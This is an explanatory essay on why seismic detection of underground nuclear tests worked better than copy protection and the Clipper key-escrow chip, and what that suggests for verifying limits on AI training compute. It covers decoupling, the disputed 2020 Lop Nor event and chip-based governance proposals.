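# Why detecting physical events proved easier than restricting general-purpose computation

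## What is the difference between detecting an event and restricting a computation?

Governments, and sometimes companies, make rules about technologies that other people hold. To enforce those rules, they must detect violations or make them impossible. During the Cold War, scientists learned to recognise underground nuclear explosions from other continents, and states still use such instruments to watch for banned tests. From the 1980s on, software publishers, film studios and the US government tried to build computers that would prevent people from copying a work and telephones that would prevent them from keeping a conversation secret from the police. These attempts mostly failed. Researchers who want rules for artificial intelligence now cite both histories, because AI is a computation but runs on machines that fill very large buildings and produce heat.

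### Cameras and limiters

Detection means learning that an act has happened, without preventing it, while restriction means preventing a device from doing something its holder wants it to do. A speed camera detects. It photographs a car that passes too fast, so the police learn that the driver broke the limit, but it does not slow the car. A speed limiter, which many lorries carry, restricts. Once the lorry reaches a set speed, the limiter stops the engine from giving more power, however hard the driver presses the pedal. The camera stands at the roadside and belongs to the police, whereas the limiter is kept overnight in the haulier's own yard, where the haulier has the time and tools to tamper with it.

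The police here are the verifier, the party that checks whether others keep a rule. The driver is the inspected party, who may want to hide what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A verifier can be confident enough to sign a treaty and still miss some cheating.

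Detecting an act from a distance depends on its physical signature, a measurable effect on its surroundings such as seismic waves, heat or power draw. Boiling a kettle, for example, warms the kitchen and makes the electricity meter run faster, but the meter does not show whether the water was for tea or soup. Similarly, a verifier who relies on signatures often cannot tell what an act was for.

A general-purpose computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory, is hard to restrict for a different reason. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, Doctorow (2011), a novelist and campaigner against copy protection, compared it to a wheel. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars, and a car without one is still a car, but it cannot order a wheel that works for everybody except bank robbers. Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program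 except the forbidden one, either. What companies sell as a limited "appliance", he argued, is a complete computer with extra software that overrides the owner's commands, which blocks the forbidden ability without removing it.

### The usual explanation

Seismic monitoring uses instruments in the ground to record the shockwaves that an explosion sends through rock, sometimes from thousands of kilometres away. The CTBTO, which is preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to enter into force, runs a worldwide network that includes these instruments. The network has detected every nuclear test North Korea declared (CTBTO, 2026).

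In key escrow, a third party keeps copies of encryption keys so that authorities can read messages. The best-known attempt used the Clipper chip, a device that scrambled telephone calls but left the police a way to listen. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the scheme as a voluntary programme.

Copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM), uses technical measures to stop the holder of a work or device from copying or altering it. Publishers put it on floppy disks in the early days of packaged software, but according to Doctorow, unprotected versions of the same programs soon circulated widely.

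Seismometers did much better than restrictions on computers, and the usual explanation, in its strongest form, is that a tester cannot control the evidence of an explosion, while the person a restriction is meant to stop has the machine that enforces it. An underground explosion sends waves through rock and across borders to instruments that belong to other people. To hide a test, a state has to prevent detection at every station within range when the explosion happens, and then do so again for the next test. Someone trying to defeat a program or chip in his own home or laboratory can take as long as he likes, and once he succeeds, others can copy his method.

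This argument is persuasive, but it compares detecting a physical event with restricting a computation, which differ in both the action and its target. We can't tell from the three histories alone which difference explains why detection proved easier. Detection might be easier than restriction whatever the target; a film studio, for example, may well find it easier to learn that pirated copies are circulating than to prevent the copying. Or computations might be harder to police than explosions by any means, because they produce fewer signs that outsiders can observe.

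Three proposals for governing AI supply some of the missing combinations. In energy monitoring, a verifier would measure the electricity that AI computing uses and the heat it gives off, either to find undeclared sites or to judge what the chips at a known site are doing. Chip tracking would follow AI chips after they leave the factory. Some versions would use what *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as hardware that accurately reports a device's location. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it has loaded.

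### What a rule on AI computing would count

Developers run large AI models on accelerators, or AI chips, which are built for the arithmetic these models use. Nvidia's H100 is one example. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often many thousands, with the power supply and cooling they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt site with roughly 10,000 H100s, or about a kilowatt per chip, as much as a small electric heater uses.

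The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces an AI model, and for the largest models it can occupy a data centre for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Both consist of enormous numbers of simple calculations, which are counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed.

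A compute threshold is an amount of computation, usually in FLOP, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Some rough arithmetic shows what that means on the ground. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in training. Suppose that a real training run gets 40 per cent of that out of each chip. Then 10,000 chips need

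10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. A thousand chips would need nearly ten months for the same total. A patient developer can therefore trade size for time, which matters because the rule counts the total while an outside observer sees mainly the size.

A test ban forbids explosions, and seismometers detect explosions. A limit on training compute is less direct, because the concern is the system that the computation might produce, rather than the computation itself. Scher and Thiergart choose training compute as an example of what to verify partly because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the resulting system. They expect that agreements may later have to cover inference as well. A verifier could therefore measure the FLOP used in training perfectly and still fail to detect a dangerous system.

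It is also unclear how well Doctorow's wheel analogy applies to AI chips. An accelerator is more specialised than a laptop, which makes it a little more like the car. But permitted and forbidden models use the same multiplications, so a designer cannot remove those a forbidden model needs without also disabling permitted models.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Calling detection easier than restriction can mean that it is more reliable, faster to develop, less expensive, or more acceptable to governments and the public. The cases rank differently on each measure.

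The usual explanation is technical reliability, meaning how well a method works against an opponent who tries to defeat it. Seismic monitoring has a far better record than copy protection on this measure. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, credits the CTBTO's network with detecting all six known North Korean tests and finds no clear, prominent case of a state breaking a test ban. The closest to an exception is a 1979 incident, which predates the network and for which the evidence is mixed. But North Korea announced its tests, so the six detections are weak evidence of how the network would perform against a state that worked hard to conceal a small one. Copy protection has been tested more severely, because some of its own customers are determined to defeat it.

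Although restricting computation proved harder than detecting events, restrictions have been quicker to develop. The CTBTO's secretariat started work in March 1997, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 of the planned 321 stations as certified at the end of 2025, almost 29 years later. The network was useful long before then. The Clipper chip already existed on the day it was announced. Fuller (1993), in *Clinton Announces New System to Protect Communications*, reported that a US government standards institute had developed it. Restrictions on AI chips may also be quick to develop. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes "offline licensing", which disables an AI chip unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator, and estimates that existing chips could potentially support it within a year if they have certain security features. This estimate does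 not cover how long the restriction would hold.

Detection and restriction burden different people. The CTBTO has an annual budget of about $130 million and nearly 300 staff, but a seismometer in another country costs the inspected party nothing. A publisher who adds copy protection needs no remote stations, and the burden falls on the buyers instead. Doctorow recalls that paying customers could not use their backups, gave up scarce computer ports to authentication plugs and carried bulky manuals around, while people who had taken the software without paying had none of these problems.

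Political acceptance is the most complicated difference. The test-ban treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia. Inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, but the sensors already operate because states may host and fund them before then. Monitoring from a distance is also easier for states to accept. Baker notes that the Soviet Union refused inspections in the first strategic arms agreements for fear of espionage, while a US negotiator of the 2010 New START treaty recalled non-interference with remote monitoring as one of the easiest points to settle.

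Key escrow met resistance at once. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, issued a call for public debate dated the same day as the White House announcement (Banisar, 1993, *CPSR Statement on White House Plan*). Copy protection got much more support from lawmakers. In 1996, the year the test ban opened for signature, a United Nations agency concluded a copyright treaty that led countries to outlaw breaking digital locks. Copy protection kept failing despite this legal support, while the test-ban monitoring network works even though its treaty has not entered into force.

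### The precedents in the AI debate

Baker's study is the fullest attempt to apply the nuclear record to AI. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on weapons, and test bans, and finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each has had no known major failure. Baker therefore expresses "qualified optimism" about agreements on AI training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. This optimism depends on demanding conditions. Somebody must first develop ways of checking chips that protect secrets, resist tampering and have an acceptable cost, and states must set up a limited system early so that they can extend it once there is the political will.

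Baker, however, proposes to borrow mostly from nuclear inspections rather than seismology. Chips would have built-in mechanisms, such as an activity log that shows any tampering, and inspectors would confirm that the chips and the mechanisms are where they should be. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do similar work when they count and measure nuclear material at sites that states have declared. The IAEA's record is mixed. Its older agreements concentrated on declared sites, and under them it failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Stronger agreements followed, but the agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Even in the nuclear field, then, verifiers have found nuclear tests much easier to detect than secret facilities.

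Baker acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to establish what a computer was doing. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) compares inspection regimes more broadly, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties, and expects that an AI treaty would need a hybrid of existing models.

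Rohlf (2024), an engineer writing on his own site, also uses the copy-protection precedent to discuss proposals for governing AI through chips, including *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. In the scheme he describes, a chip would check a signed licence before doing its authorised work and then report its usage to the licensor. Rohlf calls this "conceptually very similar" to DRM. The chip would be in an adversary's hands, and the adversary might be a state with far more money and motive than a hobbyist unlocking a phone. Nvidia, which makes the H100, has cited the other failed restriction, the Clipper chip, in arguing against controls built into its products.

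Rohlf does not say that such a lock is impossible, and he grants that the protected processor in Apple's iPhone, the CNAS report's counterexample, has largely held up in recent years. His argument is that the cost of an attack depends on whether it has to be repeated for each chip. An attacker who finds a flaw shared by every chip can unlock them all at little expense, but one who has to start afresh on each chip faces a cost that rises with the number of chips, and training a large model takes thousands. He adds that the lock must be on every sufficiently powerful chip, or the adversary will use the others. The risk that one flaw unlocks every chip distinguishes these locks from seismic monitoring more exactly than the adversary's possession of the chips alone does, since a state that hides one nuclear test still has to hide the next.

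Koopmanschap and Barten nearly reverse the usual view that detection is easier than restriction. As the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the search for hidden AI sites to fail first, because a small data centre looks like any other building, while control over known chips should hold up better. Their control regime keeps every chip in a monitored facility, where inspectors at first have continuous physical access and power to the whole building can be cut. Sellers of copy-protected software never had this kind of physical control over their customers' computers.

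## Why are underground nuclear tests hard to hide from seismometers?

A state that tests a nuclear device underground can try to weaken the seismic waves or keep the explosion small, but it cannot stop the waves from reaching instruments in other countries. An ordinary test as large as the Hiroshima bomb registers around the world. If the explosion is a thousand times smaller, the waves can be so faint that experts cannot agree whether there was an explosion. The United States and China have been arguing over such a case since February 2026.

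### From the blast to the seismometer

Weapons scientists express an explosion's energy, or yield, as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton (kt) is a thousand tonnes, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kt. Underground, this energy vaporises the rock nearest the device, melts and crushes the rock further out, and leaves a cavity. Beyond that, the shock eventually becomes too weak to break the rock, which instead bends and springs back, and the disturbance travels on as seismic waves. Seismologists call this transfer of energy coupling, and it is strong when the device is packed tightly into hard rock.

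The fastest seismic waves are P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock in the direction they travel. S waves follow, shaking the rock from side to side. Both pass through the Earth's interior, while the slower surface waves spread along the outside.

P waves from a small test may move the ground at a distant station less than wind, traffic and ocean swell do. To find them, a program compares the average ground motion over about the last second with the average over the last minute or two, and registers a signal when the shorter average rises far enough above the longer one. Kitov (2021), in *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests*, used windows of 0.8 and 120 seconds to search for small tremors at North Korea's test site.

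Many stations improve their chances of detecting a test by using an array, a group of seismometers spread over a few kilometres. A wave from a distant explosion reaches each instrument at a slightly different moment, so a computer shifts the recordings to line up the wave and then adds them. With 16 instruments, the wave becomes 16 times larger, but the noise grows only four times (the square root of 16) because it differs between instruments and partly cancels. The ratio of wave to noise is therefore four times higher than on a single instrument, though in practice the gain is somewhat smaller (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). The shifts also show which direction the wave came from.

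To locate an event, analysts work out its latitude, longitude, depth and starting time. They know how fast P waves travel, so they look for the place and time that best fit the arrival times at several stations. Each extra arrival narrows the answer. According to Kitov's list of North Korea's tests, the CTBTO's data centre used 22 arrivals to locate the 2006 test and 189 for the much larger 2017 test. The CTBTO's network is designed so that at least three of its 50 primary seismic stations are within about 2,200 km of any point on the continents.

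A single array can roughly estimate where a seismic event occurred. It measures the direction the waves came from and works out the distance from the time between the P and S waves, which grows with distance like the gap between lightning and thunder. The effect of an error in direction also grows with distance. At 700 km, an error of five degrees moves the estimated location by about 60 km.

Recordings of past explosions also help analysts detect new ones. Two explosions at the same place produce nearly the same pattern at a given station, because their waves cross the same rock. Analysts can slide the recording of a past event along new data and look for a match, even when the new signal is close to the noise. Kitov credits this technique, waveform cross-correlation, with lowering the detection threshold about tenfold. Analysts have used it to find roughly 100 aftershocks at North Korea's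 test site, most so weak that only the two nearest stations in the network recorded them. A test at a known site is therefore easier to detect than one at a new site. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, that such matching might reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less at known sites.

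### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Seismometers also record the many tremors the Earth produces naturally. The CTBTO's data centre has catalogued more than 5,000 events since 2003 in the part of Central Asia around Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, and analysts have to show which of them, if any, were explosions.

*Seismic methods for verifying nuclear test bans*, a conference paper from Columbia University, explains that the depth and location of a seismic event can be enough to identify it. Nobody can place a bomb 50 km underground, so a tremor that starts there is an earthquake. For shallow events on land, analysts look at the waves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong P waves, while an earthquake produces relatively strong S waves because two blocks of rock slide past each other.

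North Korea's test site was a good place to try the P-to-S ratio, since its last two tests set off aftershocks in almost the same place as the explosions. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, compared the ratios of all six explosions with those of six aftershocks and found the two groups at least 20 standard deviations apart. The conditions were favourable, because the waves had crossed nearly the same rock to the same stations. Analysts rarely have such a comparison at an unfamiliar site.

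Surface waves also help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion produces weak surface waves for its size, so its body-wave magnitude, which is measured from P waves, exceeds its surface-wave magnitude by more than an earthquake's usually does. The difference was between 0.90 and 1.16 for the five North Korean tests after 2006 in Kitov's list. This method has a serious weakness, because the small tests that a cheater would prefer may produce surface waves too weak to measure. Kitov's list gives no surface-wave magnitude for the smallest North Korean test, in 2006.

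There is little dispute about what caused larger events, but smaller ones are harder to identify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near Lop Nor resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of China's past tests. *Properties of three seismic events in September 2017* (2017) examined North Korea's largest test and two later tremors at the site. The test looked like an explosion, and a magnitude 4.6 tremor about eight minutes later looked like an implosion, which fits the collapse of the cavity. But the other tremor, of magnitude 3.4, looked mostly like slip on a fault with some explosion mixed in, and China's earthquake agency insisted that it was connected with an explosion.

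Good data can also help refute false accusations. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, used his organisation's analysis to reject social media claims that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret tests.

Mining blasts were once a worry for the same reason. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) reports that industry in countries such as the United States, Russia and China used about five million tonnes of explosive a year, including a few hundred blasts of more than 1 kt. If these explosives had transferred energy to the ground as efficiently as nuclear tests, they would have produced several events an hour between magnitudes 3 and 3.5. Seismic catalogues contain about a hundred times fewer such events. Miners usually set off many charges in sequence, which produces a signal 1.5 to 2 magnitudes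 weaker than a single well-coupled explosion of the same total size.

Seismic waves cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference between chemical and nuclear explosions in how efficiently they produce seismic waves under the best conditions. Proof has to come from radioactive material, which the CTBTO's radionuclide stations can detect in the air. Nuclear fission produces xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep through cracks in the rock and drift to a station in another country. Scientists then use weather records to work out where it may have come from. The method is slow, and xenon-133, one of the most useful forms, loses half its radioactivity roughly every five days. Reactors and medical-isotope plants also release it, so scientists need to find the right mixture of xenon at the right time. That would strongly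 support the seismic evidence, but finding no xenon proves little, because the gas may never escape.

### From magnitude to yield

Magnitude measures the size of seismic waves on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of one means waves ten times larger. The measurement is corrected for the distance the waves have travelled. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) describes how, on the original scale, seismologists adjusted each measurement to what an instrument 100 km from the event would have recorded.

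Seismologists can estimate yield from magnitude if they have calibrated the relation with explosions of known size. For the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in the hard rock of Kazakhstan, Khalturin and colleagues give

m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m_b is the body-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A 1 kt test has a magnitude of 4.45, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. At 0.5 kt the magnitude is 4.22, and at 0.1 kt it is 3.70. Dividing the yield by ten therefore lowers the magnitude by only three quarters of a step.

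For well-contained tests below the water table at the US site in Nevada, the relation is

m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y.

In the western United States, a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of 3.92 instead of 4.45, because the rock there absorbs more of the waves. This difference has a large effect on the estimated yield, as North Korea's tests show. The table gives the yields calculated with both relations from the magnitudes in Kitov's list.

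| Test | Body-wave magnitude | Yield by the Semipalatinsk relation | Yield by the Nevada relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.08 | 0.3 kt | 1.6 kt |
| May 2009 | 4.51 | 1.2 kt | 5.4 kt |
| February 2013 | 4.92 | 4.2 kt | 17 kt |
| January 2016 | 4.82 | 3.1 kt | 13 kt |
| September 2016 | 5.09 | 7.1 kt | 28 kt |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | 145 kt | 450 kt |

These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody calibrated either relation in North Korea and the depth of a test also affects its magnitude. But they show that seismologists can be certain a test took place and still be unsure of its yield by a factor of three to five.

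The CTBTO states that its network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more. The network's designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes, according to SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German foreign-policy institute. A 500-tonne test corresponds to magnitude 4.22 by the Semipalatinsk relation. The network recorded North Korea's first test at 4.08, slightly below this, even though one of the two nearest arrays was not yet working. Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's catalogue for the area around Lop Nor is close to complete down to about magnitude 4.0, or some 250 tonnes by the same relation. The 500-tonne figure looks reasonable, and perhaps cautious for some regions, but the CTBTO's statement gives no probability of detection, and the network's sensitivity varies by location.

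### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, experts met in Geneva to work out how to verify a nuclear test ban. According to NORSAR (1987), a Norwegian seismological institute, they proposed a worldwide network of sensitive stations, seismic arrays, and a system for exchanging data. They also foresaw that states might try to conceal tests. But they had very little data. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, the first relation between magnitude and yield was based on a series of chemical blasts and one underground nuclear test.

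Opponents of a ban soon had a stronger argument, which was that testers could disguise the size of an explosion by decoupling it. If a tester explodes a device inside a large underground cavity, less of the energy passes into the rock as seismic waves, so the explosion looks smaller than it is. A developer who spread an AI training run over several sites would similarly be trying to make it look smaller.

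Distrust made the uncertainty worse. In March 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tonnes of chemical explosive in Kyrgyzstan, and its delegation reported that the seismic waves matched those of a 5 kt nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, who co-wrote the original article on decoupling, refused to accept the claim without supporting details. Khalturin and colleagues find the claim understandable today, because explosions in that part of the Soviet Union produced larger waves than equal ones in Nevada. Their formula for the best-coupled explosions in hard rock gives a magnitude of about 4.5 for 660 tonnes, the same as the Nevada relation gives for 5 kt.

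The United States tested decoupling in 1966 with Sterling, a nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt dome, and it weakened the seismic signal. The Soviet Union also carried out a decoupled nuclear explosion, and Kitov reports that seismic stations abroad missed it. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, puts the largest reduction on record at a factor of 70, in salt, and gives a factor of 20 to 40 for other kinds of rock. It also notes that a cheater could not be sure beforehand how large the reduction would be.

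By early 1963, agreement on a complete test ban depended partly on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than results of seismic calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Testing moved underground, and NORSAR (1990) notes that the number of tests did not fall significantly.

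A US–Soviet treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kt, which made the exact relation between magnitude and yield diplomatically important. A 150 kt test at Semipalatinsk, which the treaty allowed, would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Someone who used the Nevada relation would calculate a yield of about 470 kt and wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Allegations of cheating and mutual distrust delayed the treaty, as SWP notes, and it came into force only in 1990. In the meantime, each side conducted about 300 more underground tests.

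The technical work continued through these failures. From 1976, a Group of Scientific Experts at the disarmament talks in Geneva developed and tested ways of collecting and exchanging seismic data. Daley credits the group with two decades of work on concepts later used in the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. When governments were ready for a complete ban, they had a tested design to adopt. Developing reliable detection of underground tests took about as long as a scientist's career, and for most of that time the treaty it was meant to support did not exist.

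*Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms", because no instrument can rule out very small tests. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science* from Lawrence Livermore, also said that even many stations inside a country could not identify every explosion, but left it to political and military judgement how much risk was acceptable. This second framing is more useful, because some tests will fall below any detection threshold and a government has to decide how much an undetected test of that size would matter. The 2012 report found that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tonnes and 1 kt could help a state improve its designs.

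The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because of doubts about verification. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), the 2012 report found that US and international monitoring was more capable than experts had expected in 1999.

### The tremors of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He added that China had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" (Michigan Public, 2026). The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty.

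The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, about 720 km away, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything except an explosion. In a second statement, the CTBTO said that its network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data were not enough to establish their cause with confidence.

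In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the CTBTO mentioned the tremors only in its second statement. The two statements are compatible, though, because instruments can record a tremor without providing enough evidence for analysts to call it a test.

The Semipalatinsk relation gives an idea of the yield that would fit the American claim. Solving it for Y gives

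Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kt,

or about 5 tonnes, if the explosion was fully coupled. If decoupling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, the true yield would have been nearly 0.4 kt. With the factors of 20 to 40 for other rock, it would have been between about 110 and 220 tonnes. Analysts disagree about which factor would apply. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the geology there suitable for decoupling, while Liang points out that China's earlier tests at the site were in granite and other rock.

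All these figures extrapolate the relation well beyond its data. The smallest Semipalatinsk nuclear test that Khalturin and colleagues used had a yield of 230 tonnes, more than 40 times larger than 5 tonnes. Two 9-tonne chemical explosions, which US and Soviet scientists set off in Kazakhstan in 1987, suggest that the relation is not far off at this size. Their measured magnitudes were 3.05 and 3.1, while the relation predicts 2.92. But the Nevada relation would give about 36 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, and nobody has published a calibration for Lop Nor at such low yields. Other estimates of the coupled yield are nearer to 5 tonnes than to 36. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, and the US State Department estimated 10 tonnes.

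The calculation also assumes that there was an explosion, and the seismic evidence for that is thin. NORSAR found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as expected from an explosion, but small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's verification work, told NPR that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

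The locations don't support the American case much. According to Osugi, the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are more than 100 km from the test site and about 60 km from each other. Errors of this size are quite possible with so little data, so the coordinates don't rule out a Chinese test either.

SWP takes the allegation more seriously than the CTBTO or NORSAR does. It interprets the pair of tremors as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and argues that 200 to 400 tonnes would be too much for the experiments that the treaty permits. But that estimate assumes the explosion was decoupled. Without this assumption the estimate falls to about 10 tonnes, which is much weaker evidence that the explosion was nuclear. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

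China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Independent researchers have been unable to settle the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nor from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They add that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or left no visible trace in that area. Nobody has announced finding radioactive material.

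Better processing has found more tremors but has not resolved the dispute. Kitov used cross-correlation to search the network's data from 21 to 23 June 2020 and found 30 possible events in the region around the test site. The CTBTO's catalogue listed only one, which he considers too strong to be the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests that they came from mining and other industry. Analysts would still have to check these events by hand, and Kitov did not identify any of them as a test. Lowering the detection threshold creates more work because small events are far more common than large ones and each provides less information.

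The United States is trying to improve detection at this level. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to learn how to recognise decoupled nuclear explosions, The Straits Times reported (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The explosion also released radioactive tracers. The results may help with future cases, but they cannot replace the recordings that other stations failed to make in 2020.

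If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an inspection near the estimated location to look for physical evidence. Inspectors might have settled the question, though the large uncertainty about where the tremors began would have made their search harder.

### What happened after each detection

North Korea's six announced tests raised no such doubts. Between 2006 and 2017 the body-wave magnitude of its tests rose from 4.08 to 6.07, so the waves from the last test were almost 100 times larger than those from the first. The stations quickly gave other governments reliable evidence of the tests, but those governments could not use it to make North Korea give up testing.

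Monitoring can still discourage a state that wants to appear to be keeping the ban, because the state has to weigh what it would learn from a secret test against the chance that someone would notice. Kitov considers the detection threshold low enough to discourage hidden tests of weapon size, except those that use decoupling. Nobody can count the tests that governments decided against for this reason. Such pressure was unlikely to work on North Korea, which wanted the world to know that it had a bomb.

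Successful monitoring has not brought the treaty into force either. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the US position. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before he accused China. The treaty's supporters had long expected US ratification to lead other states to ratify. Osugi now fears a series of new tests, starting with an American one.

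## Why did government key escrow for encryption fail?

The White House announced the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip for telephones, in April 1993. Crypto Museum, an online collection of cipher machines, describes it as defunct by 1996. In between, a researcher showed that owners could defeat the police access built into their own devices and still use the chip's encryption. The discovery probably made little difference, because few people had a reason to buy the chip, and anyone who wanted to keep a secret from the police could encrypt messages on an ordinary computer instead.

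### How Clipper worked

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a box that encrypted ordinary calls. It sat between a telephone and its handset and worked only if the person at the other end had one too. *Big Brother Calling*, a 1995 Wired article, describes it as about the size of a paperback. The box used DES, the standard American cipher of the time. A cipher scrambles data using a secret number called a key.

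The government worried that criminals would use these boxes to defeat wiretaps. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, hurriedly designed an alternative, which AT&T agreed to use. Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time and learned of the plan from a newspaper.

The alternative was the Clipper chip. Its cipher, Skipjack, was secret, and the chip's tamper-resistant hardware was meant to stop anyone from extracting it. Skipjack's keys were 80 binary digits (bits) long, which allows 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, keys. That is roughly 17 million times as many as DES has with its 56-bit keys, and too many for an eavesdropper to try them all.

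Each chip also had a serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. The government split each unit key into two shares and gave them to different agencies, so that neither could decrypt calls alone. Suppose a unit key were only four bits long, 1011. One agency might hold the random number 0110 and the other 1101. To combine them, the police write 1 wherever the two numbers differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1011. An agency that has only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because the other share could be any of 16 numbers, each of which would produce a different key.

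A call and a wiretap would then go like this:

1. The two boxes agreed on a session key, a fresh key for that call alone.
2. Each chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key and added its serial number. It encrypted this package again with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips, and sent the result along with the call. The designers called the package the Law Enforcement Access Field.
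3. Police with a warrant recorded the call and the access field. With the family key they removed the outer layer of encryption and read the serial number.
4. The two agencies supplied their shares for that serial number. The police combined the shares into the unit key, decrypted the session key, and used it to decrypt the conversation.

To make users send the access field, the designers built the receiving chip so that it would not decrypt anything until a valid field arrived. This restriction was meant to preserve a kind of detection, since the police wanted to hear calls rather than prevent them.

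### What Blaze found

The NSA gave Blaze samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card with a chip that included all of Clipper's functions, and agreed to let him publish his findings. He wanted to know how well the chip forced users to send a working access field. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reported that users could keep the Skipjack encryption and exchange messages with unmodified devices while sending a field that was useless to the police. Blaze later called the effort required "a very low barrier even in 1993".

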